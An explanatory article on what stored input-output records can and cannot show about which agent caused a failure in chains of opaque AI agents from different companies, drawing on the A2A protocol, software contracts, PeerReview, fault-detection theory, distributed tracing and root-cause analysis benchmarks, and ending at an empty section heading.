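# What input-output records can and cannot show about responsibility in chains of opaque AI agents

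## What is an opaque agent hop, and what does its record contain?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database, filling in a form or placing an order. In a delegation chain, each agent passes all or part of a task to the next, which may belong to a different company. Each link is a hop, in which an agent receives an input and returns an output. When a chain produces a bad result, the companies involved have to reconstruct what happened from their stored records, which usually contain little more than the messages that passed between companies. Working out what those messages can establish is partly a technical problem of logs and how to read them. It is also an older problem about causes and blame, which air accident investigators, philosophers and courts have also faced with incomplete evidence.

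An agent is opaque when the party using it cannot see its model, prompts, memory, tools or reasoning. Agents from different companies are usually opaque to one another. The party using an opaque agent does have a hop record, which is the stored input and output of one hop, with identifiers and times. The record is like a file of letters between two firms, without the minutes of the meetings where each firm decided what to write.

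In an invented example, a hospital's agent, A, asks a procurement company's agent, B, for "12 of the usual gloves". The hospital wants 12 boxes, but B orders 12 cases from a supplier's agent, C. Each case holds 10 boxes, so 120 boxes arrive.

This chain has two hops. Between A and B, the input is the request for "12 of the usual gloves" and the output is B's reply, perhaps a confirmation that it has placed the order. Between B and C, the input is an order for 12 cases and the output is C's acceptance. Both exchanges could look normal.

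### A hop under the Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard for handing tasks from one agent to another across company boundaries. It is a useful example because its specification defines, field by field, what passes between the two. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the number of supporting organisations grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Supporting a standard takes less effort than using it, though, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

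Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the first stable release, came out in March 2026. In its rules, as in internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can depart from with good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The specification only recommends or permits much of what an investigator would want.

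The agent that makes a request is the client, and the agent that answers it is the server. In the glove order, B is a server to A and a client to C. A first reads B's Agent Card, a file in which B's operator lists the agent's name, its skills, the address where it takes requests and the credentials it requires. A then sends a message, which is one turn of communication. The message's content is divided into parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

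B may reply with only a message, or it may open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a status that changes as the work proceeds, such as "submitted", "working", "completed" or "failed". The "input required" status allows B to stop and ask A a question. B should return any output of the work as an artifact, the protocol's word for an output, attached to the task. A context ID can group the tasks and messages that belong to one conversation, and a task history can hold the messages the two agents exchange while the task runs.

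Little of this is compulsory. These are the fields that each object must carry in version 1.0, and the main ones that it may lack:

| Object | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, skills, input and output formats | provider, digital signatures, security schemes |
| Message | message ID, role, at least one part | context ID, task ID, references to other tasks, metadata |
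| Task | task ID, status | context ID, artifacts, history, metadata |
| Task status | state | accompanying message, timestamp |
| Artifact | artifact ID, at least one part | name, description, metadata |

A task object that contains only an identifier and the state "completed" is therefore valid. Some smaller gaps also matter after a failure. The role field does not name a company. It is "user" for anything the client sends and "agent" for anything the server sends, so it shows the direction of a message, and the parties have to be identified from the credentials and certificates of the underlying connection. A message has no field for the time of sending. Only the task's status has a timestamp, which is optional, so the times in a hop record will mostly come from each company's own logs. Where a part holds a link, the record keeps the address, but the file at that address can change or disappear.

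The task history may be incomplete because the server decides which messages go into it. It may omit messages sent before the task opened, as well as passing progress updates. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client must not rely on the history to contain important messages unless the two sides have separately agreed that it will. If B had asked whether the hospital wanted boxes or cases before opening a task, B's server could have left out both the question and the answer without breaking the specification. A's best evidence of that exchange would be its own copy.

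### Opaque execution

One of the protocol's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents work together using what they declare and exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, this helps preserve data privacy and intellectual property. A procurement company would care about both, since B's instructions may contain negotiated prices and B's memory may contain other customers' orders.

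The principle lets companies withhold or disclose these things. Two companies can agree on an extension that adds their own fields to the standard ones. One example extension in the specification attaches a list of sources to a research summary, and companies could use one to name sub-agents in the same way.

Version 1.0 does not require an agent to report that it has passed a task on, so B need not tell A about C. The Agent Card has no field for subcontractors, and the task object has none for agents that did part of the work. The definition of a server covers "an agent or agentic system", so what looks like one agent from outside may be several.

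An authorisation request can still reveal a sub-agent by accident. If B needs new authorisation to call C, it may put its task for A into the state "authorisation required". It must then explain what it needs, unless the two sides have settled those details elsewhere. If A is working for another agent, A may pass the request up to that agent, creating a chain of waiting tasks. But B may have other ways to get authorisation, and if it already has an account with C, it needs no new authorisation.

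### What the record leaves out

For the hop between A and B, the record would hold the request, B's reply, perhaps a task ID and a context ID, and some times. It would lack:

- The model behind B. The Agent Card gives a version number for the agent, which the operator assigns, but it has no field for the model, and the task object has no field for the version of the agent that handled it.
- B's system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that its operator gave it.
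- B's memory. Agents may use a context ID to keep track of earlier conversations and other internal state. The ID appears in the record and the state does not, and the server may delete that state under a policy of its own.
- B's use of tools. Agents often reach databases and other software through a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol, and those exchanges take place inside the hop. If B looked up gloves in a catalogue, A gets neither the query nor the result.
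- B's reasoning, including whether it registered that the request had no unit.
- Any sub-agent, and whatever B sent to it.
- The person at the hospital who wanted the gloves.

The record contains A's full request, but the meaning of "usual" depends on something the record omits, such as an earlier order, a stored preference, or a line in B's instructions. Someone who reads the record years later will not know which product or which unit "the usual gloves" meant to B.

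The cloud data company Eon met some of these gaps when it put three specialist agents of its own assistant behind A2A, as Rachel Neriya Schifter describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (information about where an answer came from) for a second person to check the answer. Eon would still choose A2A again. But its engineers could presumably look inside their own agents when the messages did not contain enough information, whereas the hospital has no such access to B.

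### Two logs for every hop

A hop normally leaves two records, because the operators of the calling agent, A, and the called agent, B, each log the request and the reply as their own agent sent or received them. If both operators log honestly and completely, the two records match.

Each organization's log covers only what its own systems sent, received or stored. The hospital can produce its request for "12 of the usual gloves" and B's reply. It has no copy of the order to C, and it may not learn that C exists until the delivery arrives. The supplier can produce an order for 12 cases, which it filled correctly, but has no evidence that anyone wanted boxes. Only the procurement company has the messages from both hops and whatever B stored in between, and it may have the most to lose by disclosing them.

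Even if all three companies agree to pool their logs, they still have to work out which entries belong together. Under A2A, the server generates the ID of each new task and the client cannot choose it, so the task B does for A and the task C does for B have different IDs, and no required field links them. B can add a linking reference, and many companies run tracing software that attaches a shared ID to every step, but both depend on the companies' cooperation.

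The hospital cannot simply ask C's server either. The specification requires servers to return only what the caller is authorized to see, and forbids them to reveal that anything else exists. Unless C has given the hospital access, a query from A about B's order should get the same answer as a query about an order nobody placed. This rule protects C's customers from one another, but after a failure it also prevents the hospital from inspecting the hop where the word "cases" first appears.

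Each company decides how much its logs contain. A2A recommends keeping audit trails for sensitive operations, minimizing personal data in logs, and limiting how long data is retained. A company can follow all of this advice and still have little log data left by the time a dispute starts.

### Four questions about a failure

The question of whose fault the glove order was combines four questions: who sent what, where the error entered the chain, why it occurred, and who is accountable for it. These require different evidence, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

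To establish which party sent which message, the companies need an attributable record. The Linux Foundation presents signed Agent Cards as a way to verify identity, but the signature is optional and covers only the card, not the messages. Companies can add signed receipts for individual messages, which prove who sent a message but not why. In the glove order, sound records of both hops would show that A sent B a request for "12 of the usual gloves" and that B sent C an order for 12 cases.

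Localisation is the search for the hop or step at which a failure originated. The two records show that the number 12 reached B without a unit and left B with one, so the change happened at B. Whether the change was the error depends on what B should have understood. Someone who thinks A should have written "boxes" will look at the same records and place the error in A's request.

A causal explanation of the failure would include why B wrote "cases" and what would have prevented it. B's memory may have contained an earlier order by the case, its operator may have instructed it to buy in cases, C's catalogue may have offered gloves only by the case, or the model may have guessed. Any of these could have produced the same two messages, and each would need a different fix.

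Deciding who is responsible for the 108 surplus boxes requires a standard of conduct as well as facts, and the messages do not supply that standard. If the contract between the hospital and the procurement company treats requests without a unit as requests for boxes, B's order departed from the contract, whatever happened inside B. If the contract makes the case the default unit, B did what the hospital had agreed to, even though the messages are the same.

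## What can a complete chain of inputs and outputs prove?

Suppose all three companies in the glove order hand over their logs, nobody has altered or left out a message, and each agent has a specification precise enough for an outsider to check its messages against. The outsider can then use the logs to identify the agent that went wrong, without seeing its model, memory or reasoning.

A specification of this kind defines which inputs the agent must accept and what it may send in response. The specifications must also fit together, so that if every agent complies, the chain delivers what the customer wanted. If the delivery is wrong, at least one agent must have sent something that its specification ruled out. The agent that sent the earliest such message was working from valid input, because every agent had complied up to that point, so another agent's mistake cannot excuse it. An investigator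 can find that message by reading the pooled logs in order and checking each entry against the sender's specification.

If A had written "12 boxes" and B had ordered 12 cases from C, those two messages would prove that B was in breach, provided that B's specification told it to keep the product, quantity and unit of the request. The proof would hold whether the word "cases" came from a memory, an instruction or a guess. C would not be at fault, even though the surplus came from its warehouse, because it received a valid order and filled it. The proof requires the records of both hops, and the hospital holds only one of them.

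A actually wrote "12 of the usual gloves", with no unit, so a rule about keeping the request's unit neither permits nor forbids "cases". B would be in breach only under some further rule, such as a duty to ask when a unit is missing. Proving that breach would mean showing that B never asked, which is harder than showing that a word was wrong.

Computer scientists have worked out versions of this argument for program modules, computer networks and safety-critical machines. Their results hold only under conditions that language-model agents often do not meet.

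### Contracts between program modules

A software contract is a set of checks on the values that pass in and out of a function while a program runs. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function f that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. The contract system blames the caller if it passes 5, and blames f if the caller passes 10 and f returns 150. A contract can also check the result against the input. The paper's contract for a square-root function requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the argument, much as B's order must match the unit in A's request.

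Blame is harder to assign when one function receives another function as its input, because no test can show in advance how the received function will behave every time. Findler and Felleisen postpone the check until someone calls it with an actual value. They write the contract of such a function, g, as

(above 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99

The part in brackets describes the function that g receives. Responsibility for a condition depends on how many arrows have that condition on their left. If the number is even, g is responsible, and if it is odd, g's caller is. "Above 9" is to the left of both arrows, so if g calls the received function with 0, g is to blame. The "0 to 99" inside the brackets is to the left of one arrow, so if the received function returns −10, g's caller is to blame.

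So each party is responsible for what it supplied. Under this rule, the hospital in the glove order would be responsible for C's mistakes if it had told B to use C. If B had picked C, B would be responsible to the hospital for those mistakes.

Contracts check only the properties that someone has written down, so blame can fall on a component that merely passed on a bad value. Lazarek, King and colleagues (2020), in *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, illustrate this with a program that lists prime numbers and wrongly includes 4. The contract system blames the list, whose contract requires primes. The list gets its numbers from a sieve function with no contract. Once a programmer adds a strict contract to that function, the blame moves there. The sieve function relies on a sift function, which should remove multiples. Adding a strict contract to sift moves the blame again, to the component that contains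 the bug.

Lazarek and colleagues tested how often this method works, using seven programs written in Racket with 10 to 59 components each. They planted one small bug at a time, for example by deleting a statement or changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". They wrote contracts for the components at three strengths: no check, a check on the type of value, and a detailed description of correct behaviour. An automated procedure started from random mixtures of these strengths, tightened the contract of whichever component the system blamed, and reran the program, repeating these steps until it could tighten no further.

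Blame ended on the faulty component in 99.4% of about 43,700 searches. All 276 failures came from one program, which draws maps for a game, and they made up 7% of that program's searches. In three searches in another program, blame appeared to move away from the bug before reaching it, which the researchers attributed largely to how they measured distance. The success rate doesn't cover bugs that even the strictest contracts did not detect, because the researchers excluded them. Each planted bug was also in a single location, unlike many real faults.

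Failures like the 276 misses can also occur in chains of agents. In a simplified version of the game program, a shared source supplies the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 30 in turn. One component should take two numbers and another should take one, and a contract rejects anything above 10. A bug makes the first component take three, so the second receives 30 and is blamed, though it did nothing wrong. Racket's standard contracts could not shift the blame to the first component because the broken rule concerned how often each component could draw on the source. Agents can share a budget or a stock of goods in the same way. If one agent overspends a ward's budget, a later agent's ordinary order may exceed the limit, and checking each hop separately will then identify the wrong agent.

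Later work on blame in gradual typing, where programmers add type checks to some parts of a program and leave others unchecked, has had mixed results. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) found that imprecise blame was in most scenarios as helpful to a programmer as provably correct blame. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) found that run-time checks gave significantly better debugging hints when combined with blame. Both studies measured how much blame helps programmers find bugs, where looking in the wrong module first wastes a few minutes, but a company that takes the blame for a neighbouring company's mistake may have to pay for it.

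### Checking a log by replay

A contract system has access to every value that crosses a boundary it monitors, but a company in a chain may gain by changing its own log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system designed for this situation, where the operators of a network's computers, or nodes, may not trust one another.

Each PeerReview node logs every message it sends or receives. Every log entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes all the fingerprints after it. When a node sends a message, it includes a signed copy of its latest fingerprint, and the receiver returns its own with the acknowledgement. Each side then has proof of what the other's log contained at that moment. If a node later rewrites those entries, its log will no longer match the fingerprint it signed.

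Other nodes, called witnesses, collect the signed fingerprints, which helps catch a node that treats two clients inconsistently. For example, a server with 10 units of storage might grant 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it, and the server could hide the conflict by keeping a separate log for each client. The witnesses would find that the fingerprints do not belong to a single log.

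To check a node's conduct, a witness starts a copy of its reference implementation, the software that the node should be running, from a saved state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the results with the logged outputs. Any difference is proof of a fault, and other nodes can verify it for themselves. Haeberlen and colleagues list six assumptions behind the design, and agents from different companies meet only some of them:

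| Assumption | Language-model agents from different companies |
|---|---|
| A node's software is deterministic: the same state and inputs always give the same outputs | Usually false, because models normally choose words by sampling from probabilities |
| Checkers have a reference implementation that they can start from a saved state | False while the agents are opaque |
| Each node has a signing key tied to its identity | Companies can arrange this |
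| Nobody can forge a matching fingerprint | True with standard cryptography |
| Messages between correct nodes arrive eventually if the sender keeps trying | Normally true |
| Either the node or at least one of its witnesses is correct | Possible, if the company lets an honest outsider read its log |

Even if B's operator recorded every random choice and gave a witness a full copy of the agent, replay would not settle the glove dispute. The copy would write "12 cases" again, and PeerReview would class B as correct, because it counts a node as faulty only if the node departs from its reference implementation. Replay can show that a company ran the software it declared, but not whether that software should have written "cases".

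Haeberlen and colleagues describe this limit as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. In their example, the users of a shared storage system declare how much space they will contribute. If the protocol accepts zero, a freeloader who declares zero has broken no rule. PeerReview can expose freeloaders only if the protocol sets a minimum.

Written rules suit language-model agents better than replay does. A rule such as "keep the unit of the request" allows many wordings of the same order, so a checker can apply it to a log without reproducing the agent's exact words. CATS, an earlier storage system that Haeberlen and colleagues discuss, used rules this way. But someone has to write the rules for each service, and PeerReview used replay to avoid that work.

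### Wrong messages and missing messages

PeerReview cannot detect every fault, and Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), work out which faults any system of this kind can detect. They begin with every possible history of a network. Each signed message eliminates the histories in which nobody sent it. The observers, who are honest nodes pooling their evidence, then look at who behaved correctly in the histories that remain. Depending on the answer, a fault by one or more suspects falls into one of four classes:

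- A fault is non-observable if every node behaved correctly in at least one remaining history.
- It is ambiguous if the observers know that some node is faulty, but at least one remaining history clears all the suspects.
- It is a commission fault if the messages that nodes did send are enough to eliminate every history that clears all the suspects.
- It is an omission fault if eliminating those histories also requires knowing that some message was never sent or received.

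They prove that a detector can expose commission and omission faults, but that no detector can reliably expose the other two classes. In one of their examples, two nodes should each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and reports the sum. The reported sum is 23. The highest correct sum is 20, so at least one node is at fault. Either sender may have sent too large a number, or the third node may have added wrongly, and the sum alone does not show which happened.

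The hospital could be in a similar position if A had asked for 12 boxes and the evidence were A's request, B's confirmation and a delivery note from C for 120 boxes. Either B ordered the wrong amount or C misread a correct order, so the fault is ambiguous if the hospital accuses B alone. B's signed order for 12 cases would make it a commission fault by B. But if A had asked for "12 of the usual gloves", any fault would be non-observable even with that order, because the evidence would also fit a history in which "usual" meant cases and nobody did anything wrong.

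Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define correct behaviour by an algorithm that fixes a node's output for every state and input. Language-model agents have no such algorithm to be judged against, only a specification that usually allows many outputs. This makes faults harder to detect, because more histories are consistent with every agent having complied.

Proving that a message is missing is harder than proving that one is wrong, because a missing message may still arrive. If B has not answered A, B may have ignored the request, or the network may be slow. PeerReview marks a silent node only as "suspected" and withdraws the mark when the node responds, while a node that sends a provably wrong message stays "exposed". Detecting omissions also takes more messages. In a network of 10 nodes of which up to 6 may be faulty, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's formulas give a worst case of 8 messages for each original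 message to detect wrong messages (commission faults) and 22 to detect missing ones (omission faults). If all the correct nodes must also agree on who omitted a message, the worst case is 81.

Observers could establish an omission if they knew the maximum time that messages and processing can take. Companies can do something similar with a contract that makes a late reply a breach in itself, as long as someone can confirm when messages arrived.

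### Which breach caused the failure?

An agent can break its specification without causing the failure in dispute. Say that A asked for 12 boxes, B ordered 12 cases and C delivered them a day late. Both B and C are in breach, but the hospital wants to know why it has 108 boxes too many. *Fault ascription* means identifying the components whose faulty behaviour caused a system to fail, as Gössler and Stefani define it in *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020). Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, do this by asking what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. In outline, the analysis goes as follows:

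1. Find the points in the log where a component broke its specification.
2. Choose one component and replace its faulty behaviour with behaviour that its specification allows.
3. Keep what happened before the breach, and work out how the other components would have responded to the change.
4. Check whether the failure still occurs.

If B had ordered 12 boxes, C would have delivered 12 boxes a day late and there would have been no surplus. If C had delivered on time, the hospital would still have received 120 boxes, but a day earlier. The surplus therefore depended on B's breach and not on C's, although C may still owe the hospital something for the delay.

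This kind of analysis does not always require seeing inside the components. *A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Wang et al., 2013) presents a version for systems in which only the events at component boundaries are visible. Someone with a set of hop records is in a similar position.

According to *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017), an analysis gives a sound result only if the log contains the necessary observations and the model used in the analysis matches the system that produced the log. In the paper's example, a patient receives an overdose of pain medication from a pump. The pump may have run slightly fast, the safety device that should have stopped it may have reacted late, and the patient may have been unusually sensitive to the drug. A log could show that the pump ran fast, but whether this mattered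 depends on how the drug acts on the patient over time.

The glove analysis also needs a model of C. If C's software ships what customers order, its specification can serve as the model. If C is a language-model agent, its specification may allow several responses to an order for 12 boxes, including sending a full case when single boxes are out of stock. Correcting B's order would then prevent the surplus in some possible histories but not in others. Engineers call this freedom non-determinism, and Gössler and colleagues say that theories of causation must be able to handle it.

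The way an analyst writes the model can also change the result. Gössler and colleagues describe a lamp controlled by three switches, A, B and C, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches share a value. An equivalent rule is that the lamp is on when at least one of the three values is unused. When A is 1 and B and C are both −1, the lamp is on. Under a leading definition of causation, published by Joseph Halpern in 2015, the settings of B and C are the only causes if the model uses the first rule. If it uses the second, with an intermediate variable for each value, A's setting is also a cause. Two companies could therefore describe the same chain accurately and reach different conclusions about who caused the failure. Gössler and colleagues argue that a sound definition should not allow this. Until there is one, companies would benefit from agreeing on the model before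 a dispute starts.

### Different histories with the same record

Two histories are observationally equivalent if they leave exactly the same record. For the glove order, two such histories are:

- B's memory contains an earlier order by the case, and B orders 12 cases.
- B's memory is empty, its model guesses the unit, and B orders 12 cases.

A and C hold the same messages in both histories, so any method that relies only on those messages must reach the same conclusion in both. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use this reasoning to prove that no detector can expose a non-observable fault. They construct two histories that give observers identical evidence, one that contains the fault and one in which every node is correct. A reliable detector would have to accuse a suspect in the first history and nobody in the second, which is impossible on the same evidence.

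Whether two histories are equivalent depends on what the record contains. A dated copy of B's memory would distinguish the two glove histories, but not two histories that differ only in which version of the model was running.

The difference between equivalent histories doesn't matter for some purposes. If A had asked for 12 boxes, B would be in breach in both glove histories, and the hospital could prove the breach without knowing which history took place. Only B's operator would need to know that, in order to prevent a repeat.

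Gössler and colleagues consider a stricter equivalence, where two components behave identically from the outside in every setting. They suggest that swapping one for the other should not change the result of a causal analysis. The two versions of B have matched on only one order, so they have not met that standard. A version that relies on memory and a version that guesses might well respond differently to the next request.

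## How well do traces reveal the cause of failures in ordinary distributed software?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers who run large websites had to work out which log entries belong to the same job, and they have standard tools for it. They have also spent more than twenty years developing ways to trace a failure to its source.

### Traces, spans and identifiers

Many websites consist of microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another over a network. When a customer presses "buy", one service may check the stock while another takes the payment. A distributed trace records what follows from that click as a set of spans, each of which covers one operation, such as the stock check, and gives its start and end times.

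Each span has its own ID, as Google Cloud's *trace context* explains. It also has the trace ID, which every span in the request shares, and the ID of the span that called it. Tracing software uses these IDs to rebuild the tree of calls.

This works only if the services pass the identifiers along. *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines the traceparent header, a line of text sent with each web request. It contains a version number, a 32-character trace ID, a 16-character ID for the caller's current operation, and a flag that shows whether the caller may have recorded the request. A service that joins the trace keeps the trace ID and replaces the caller's operation ID with its own before calling another service. If all three companies in the glove order did this, the hospital's request and B's order to C would share a trace ID. A2A's task IDs do not provide such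 a shared identifier.

B has other options when an identifier arrives from the hospital:

- B can pass the header on unchanged, as simple relays often do. In the trace, C's work would then appear to follow directly from A's, with no sign of B.
- B can start a new trace with a new ID. W3C permits this for privacy, because a downstream service could otherwise link separate requests from one transaction, but it asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum.
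- B can start a new trace and keep a link to the old one. The monitoring company Datadog offers this as a setting in Datadog's *trace context propagation*, although its default is to continue the incoming trace.

Security is another reason to restart a trace. W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge trace IDs that collide with real ones, or flag so many requests for recording that the service runs up a large bill. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advises services not to accept trace IDs or recording flags from clients outside their trust boundary. *Context propagation*, from the open-source monitoring framework OpenTelemetry, suggests that a company may want to withhold internal IDs from external services because they might reveal how its systems work. A cautious company may therefore break the trace at its own boundary, where the glove investigation needs it to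 continue.

A shared ID also helps only if the services recorded their spans. Recording every request can cost too much, so many services keep only a sample, and they may ignore the caller's sampling flag. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) describes traces as "often broken" because a service loses the identifiers or restarts the trace. It also says that tracing tools have no common format for the trace data itself, so companies with different tools may struggle to combine their spans even when the IDs match.

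### Ranking the suspects

Root-cause analysis (RCA) is the search for the underlying cause of a failure. It usually begins with finding the service where the failure started. RCA tools commonly use data on how long each service took, which services returned errors, and which services called which.

In an invented online shop, a service named Checkout calls Orders. Orders calls Prices and then Stock, and Stock calls a database. Each service waits for a reply before it continues. Checkout normally takes 100 milliseconds, but today it takes 400. "Own time" in this table is a service's total time minus its waits for the services it calls:

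| Service | Total time, normally | Total time, today | Own time, normally | Own time, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 100 | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Orders | 80 | 380 | 10 | 10 |
| Prices | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stock | 30 | 330 | 10 | 10 |
| Database | 20 | 320 | 20 | 320 |

Checkout has the longest total time only because it waits for every service below it. The database is the only service whose own time has changed, so a tool that ranks possible causes by own time would put the database first.

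The fault is in Stock, not the database. The trace contains 16 database spans where there is normally one, and each takes the usual 20 milliseconds. A new version of Stock looks up the 16 items in the basket one at a time instead of all together. The time spent in Stock itself has not changed, but the trace is enough to find the fault because it shows which service made each call. It does not show why the new version behaves this way, so an engineer would have to read the code.

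Errors can spread up the graph in the same way. If the database had failed outright, Stock, Orders and Checkout might each have returned an error, and the customer would have seen only Checkout's.

Automated methods turn this reasoning into scores. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the GALA system builds a graph of causal links between measurements and ranks the possible causes with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages by their links. It also scores spans for unusual behaviour, and language-model agents then reorder the list. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) describes another method, CIRCA, which treats a root cause as an outside intervention in a network of causes. Roughly, CIRCA looks for a service that changed in a way its dependencies do not explain. Orders slowed by 300 milliseconds, but it waits for Stock, which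 slowed by the same amount, so Stock's delay accounts for the delay in Orders.

### Inferring the path from messages alone

Some systems have no shared trace IDs. In *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) looked for the causes of delay in systems built from different vendors' software, usually without access to the source code. They wanted to reconstruct the paths of requests from little more than the time, sender and receiver of each message.

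Their "nesting" algorithm works on calls that wait for a reply. If B calls C after A has called B and before B has answered, A's call may have caused B's. When many requests overlap, each call can have several possible causes, so the algorithm looks for delays that recur. Suppose A calls B at 0 and 10 milliseconds, and B calls C at 20 and 30 milliseconds, before answering either request. The four possible pairings have delays of 20, 30, 10 and 20 milliseconds. Each of B's calls has two possible causes, so each pairing adds half a point to the score for its delay. The 20-millisecond delay scores one point and the other two score half a point each, so the algorithm pairs A's first call with B's first and A's second with B's second.

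A "convolution" algorithm handles messages that do not need a reply. It treats the messages arriving at a node and the messages leaving it as two signals, and looks for a time shift at which they resemble each other.

Aguilera and colleagues tested the methods on simulated traffic and on real software. In a demonstration online shop, they added a delay of 50 milliseconds to one component that called no others. For one type of page, the nesting algorithm showed that component's average time rising from 3 to 68 milliseconds. The times of all the components above it also rose, and the time for the whole page rose from 45 to 96 milliseconds, so an engineer could follow the increase down the tree to its source.

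They also used the convolution algorithm to try to reconstruct the routes of 11,683 emails that one of the researchers had received, from 81,044 records of one server passing a message to another. Between 21% and 29% of what it found was false. Nearly all of these errors disappeared when they ignored paths with fewer than 100 messages, and the algorithm missed no frequent path.

This reliance on frequent paths is a problem for disputes, which may concern a single order. The convolution algorithm cannot find rare events. The nesting algorithm can, but it favours common patterns unless few calls overlap. Both also need most of the messages. In simulations, the nesting algorithm worked as well as usual when less than about 1% of messages were missing and tolerably when less than about 10% were, but the hospital lacks half the messages in the glove order.

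*WAP5* (Reynolds, Wiener and colleagues) extended this approach to applications running across wide-area networks, again to find delays. Aguilera and colleagues said in 2003 that their tools were not meant to check whether a system behaved correctly or to diagnose faulty behaviour.

### Tests on known failures

Researchers test root cause analysis (RCA) methods on failures whose causes they already know. The field had no standard benchmark with large datasets, so Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *RCAEval*, which includes 735 failures from three microservice systems and 15 existing methods for comparison. Some of these methods use only metrics, which are regular measurements such as processor load, while others use traces or combine several sources. The benchmark can score whether a method identifies the faulty service or, in finer detail, the measurement that reveals the fault.

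*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis that builds on this benchmark, counts 11 types of fault in it. It also compares nine causal discovery methods, which try to infer a graph of causes from measurements, and 21 RCA methods based on causal inference. Such methods have to account for confounders. If Prices and Stock run on the same overloaded machine, they will slow down together, and a method that ignores the shared machine may attribute one's slowdown to the other.

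OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, tests how well language models find the causes of software failures. It contains 335 real failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), and the best model initially solved about 11% of the failures, even with an agent designed for the task. Models have improved considerably since then, but *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models still solve well under half.

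The newer scores are hard to compare. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* points out that one system, OpsAgent, trains on 60% of the benchmark. Two others, mABC and Flow-of-Action, identify the location and type of a fault but not when it began. The OpenRCA scores quoted for these two come from another team's attempt to reproduce them, and neither system has public code that others can rerun.

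A low score could reflect poor reasoning, too much data for the model to read, or badly designed software around the model. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to isolate the reasoning by testing six open-source models on OpenRCA and another set of cases, GAIA. Each model worked in three ways: alternating between reasoning and actions, planning first and then acting, or answering without an agent. They identified 16 common reasoning failures, some of which predicted whether the final answer would be right. A language model labelled the failures, so the labels may contain errors. *EviRCA* (2026) instead splits the work into two stages, one to extract evidence from the data and one to reason about it.

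A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. OpenRCA originally graded only the cause a model named. Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also includes the steps by which each cause led to the failure, and many of the correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence, according to *DataTrace*. AgentLens, a study of coding agents, similarly found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a working fix through a chaotic or unverified process.

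An engineer may not mind a lucky guess if it gets the website running again. But a company accused of causing a loss could reasonably ask for evidence, which a correct guess alone doesn't provide. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, defines root cause analysis to include justifying why a suspected cause was chosen.

### From microservices to agents

Dependency graphs and timing should carry over to chains of agents. If the gloves had arrived late because C left B's order unanswered for two days, the combined spans of the three companies would show that the delay occurred at C. A hop record is much shorter than 68 gigabytes of monitoring data and mostly in ordinary language, so an investigator may find it easier to read.

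But the actual glove order might not have triggered an alarm. B replied promptly, C accepted the order, and both tasks could have ended as "completed". RCA methods usually start from something abnormal, such as a slow response or an error code, and here only a word was wrong. The algorithms of Aguilera and colleagues do not read message contents, so they would give the same result for "12 boxes" and "12 cases". Ordinary software can fail this way too, for example when a pricing service returns yesterday's price, but agents are probably more prone to it because they exchange so much free text. Zhu and Pu found that models given OpenTelemetry-style records of agent runs detected nearly every failure but almost never located its origin.

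If B's operator monitored order quantities, an order ten times the usual size would stand out. But someone would have to think of that check in advance, and the next mistake might be in a delivery address, which the check would miss.

Ownership makes a larger difference. Aguilera and colleagues say in their slides that their tools are meant to help engineers "choose which black boxes to open". An engineer at the online shop who suspects Stock can read its code, restore last week's version and see whether Checkout recovers. Other researchers have disturbed parts of a running system, for example by briefly locking a database table, to find out what depends on them. The hospital cannot lock C's catalogue or restore last week's version of B. B's operator may be able to restore B, but it is a party to the dispute.

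## How often is the right agent found from the records of a failed agent chain?

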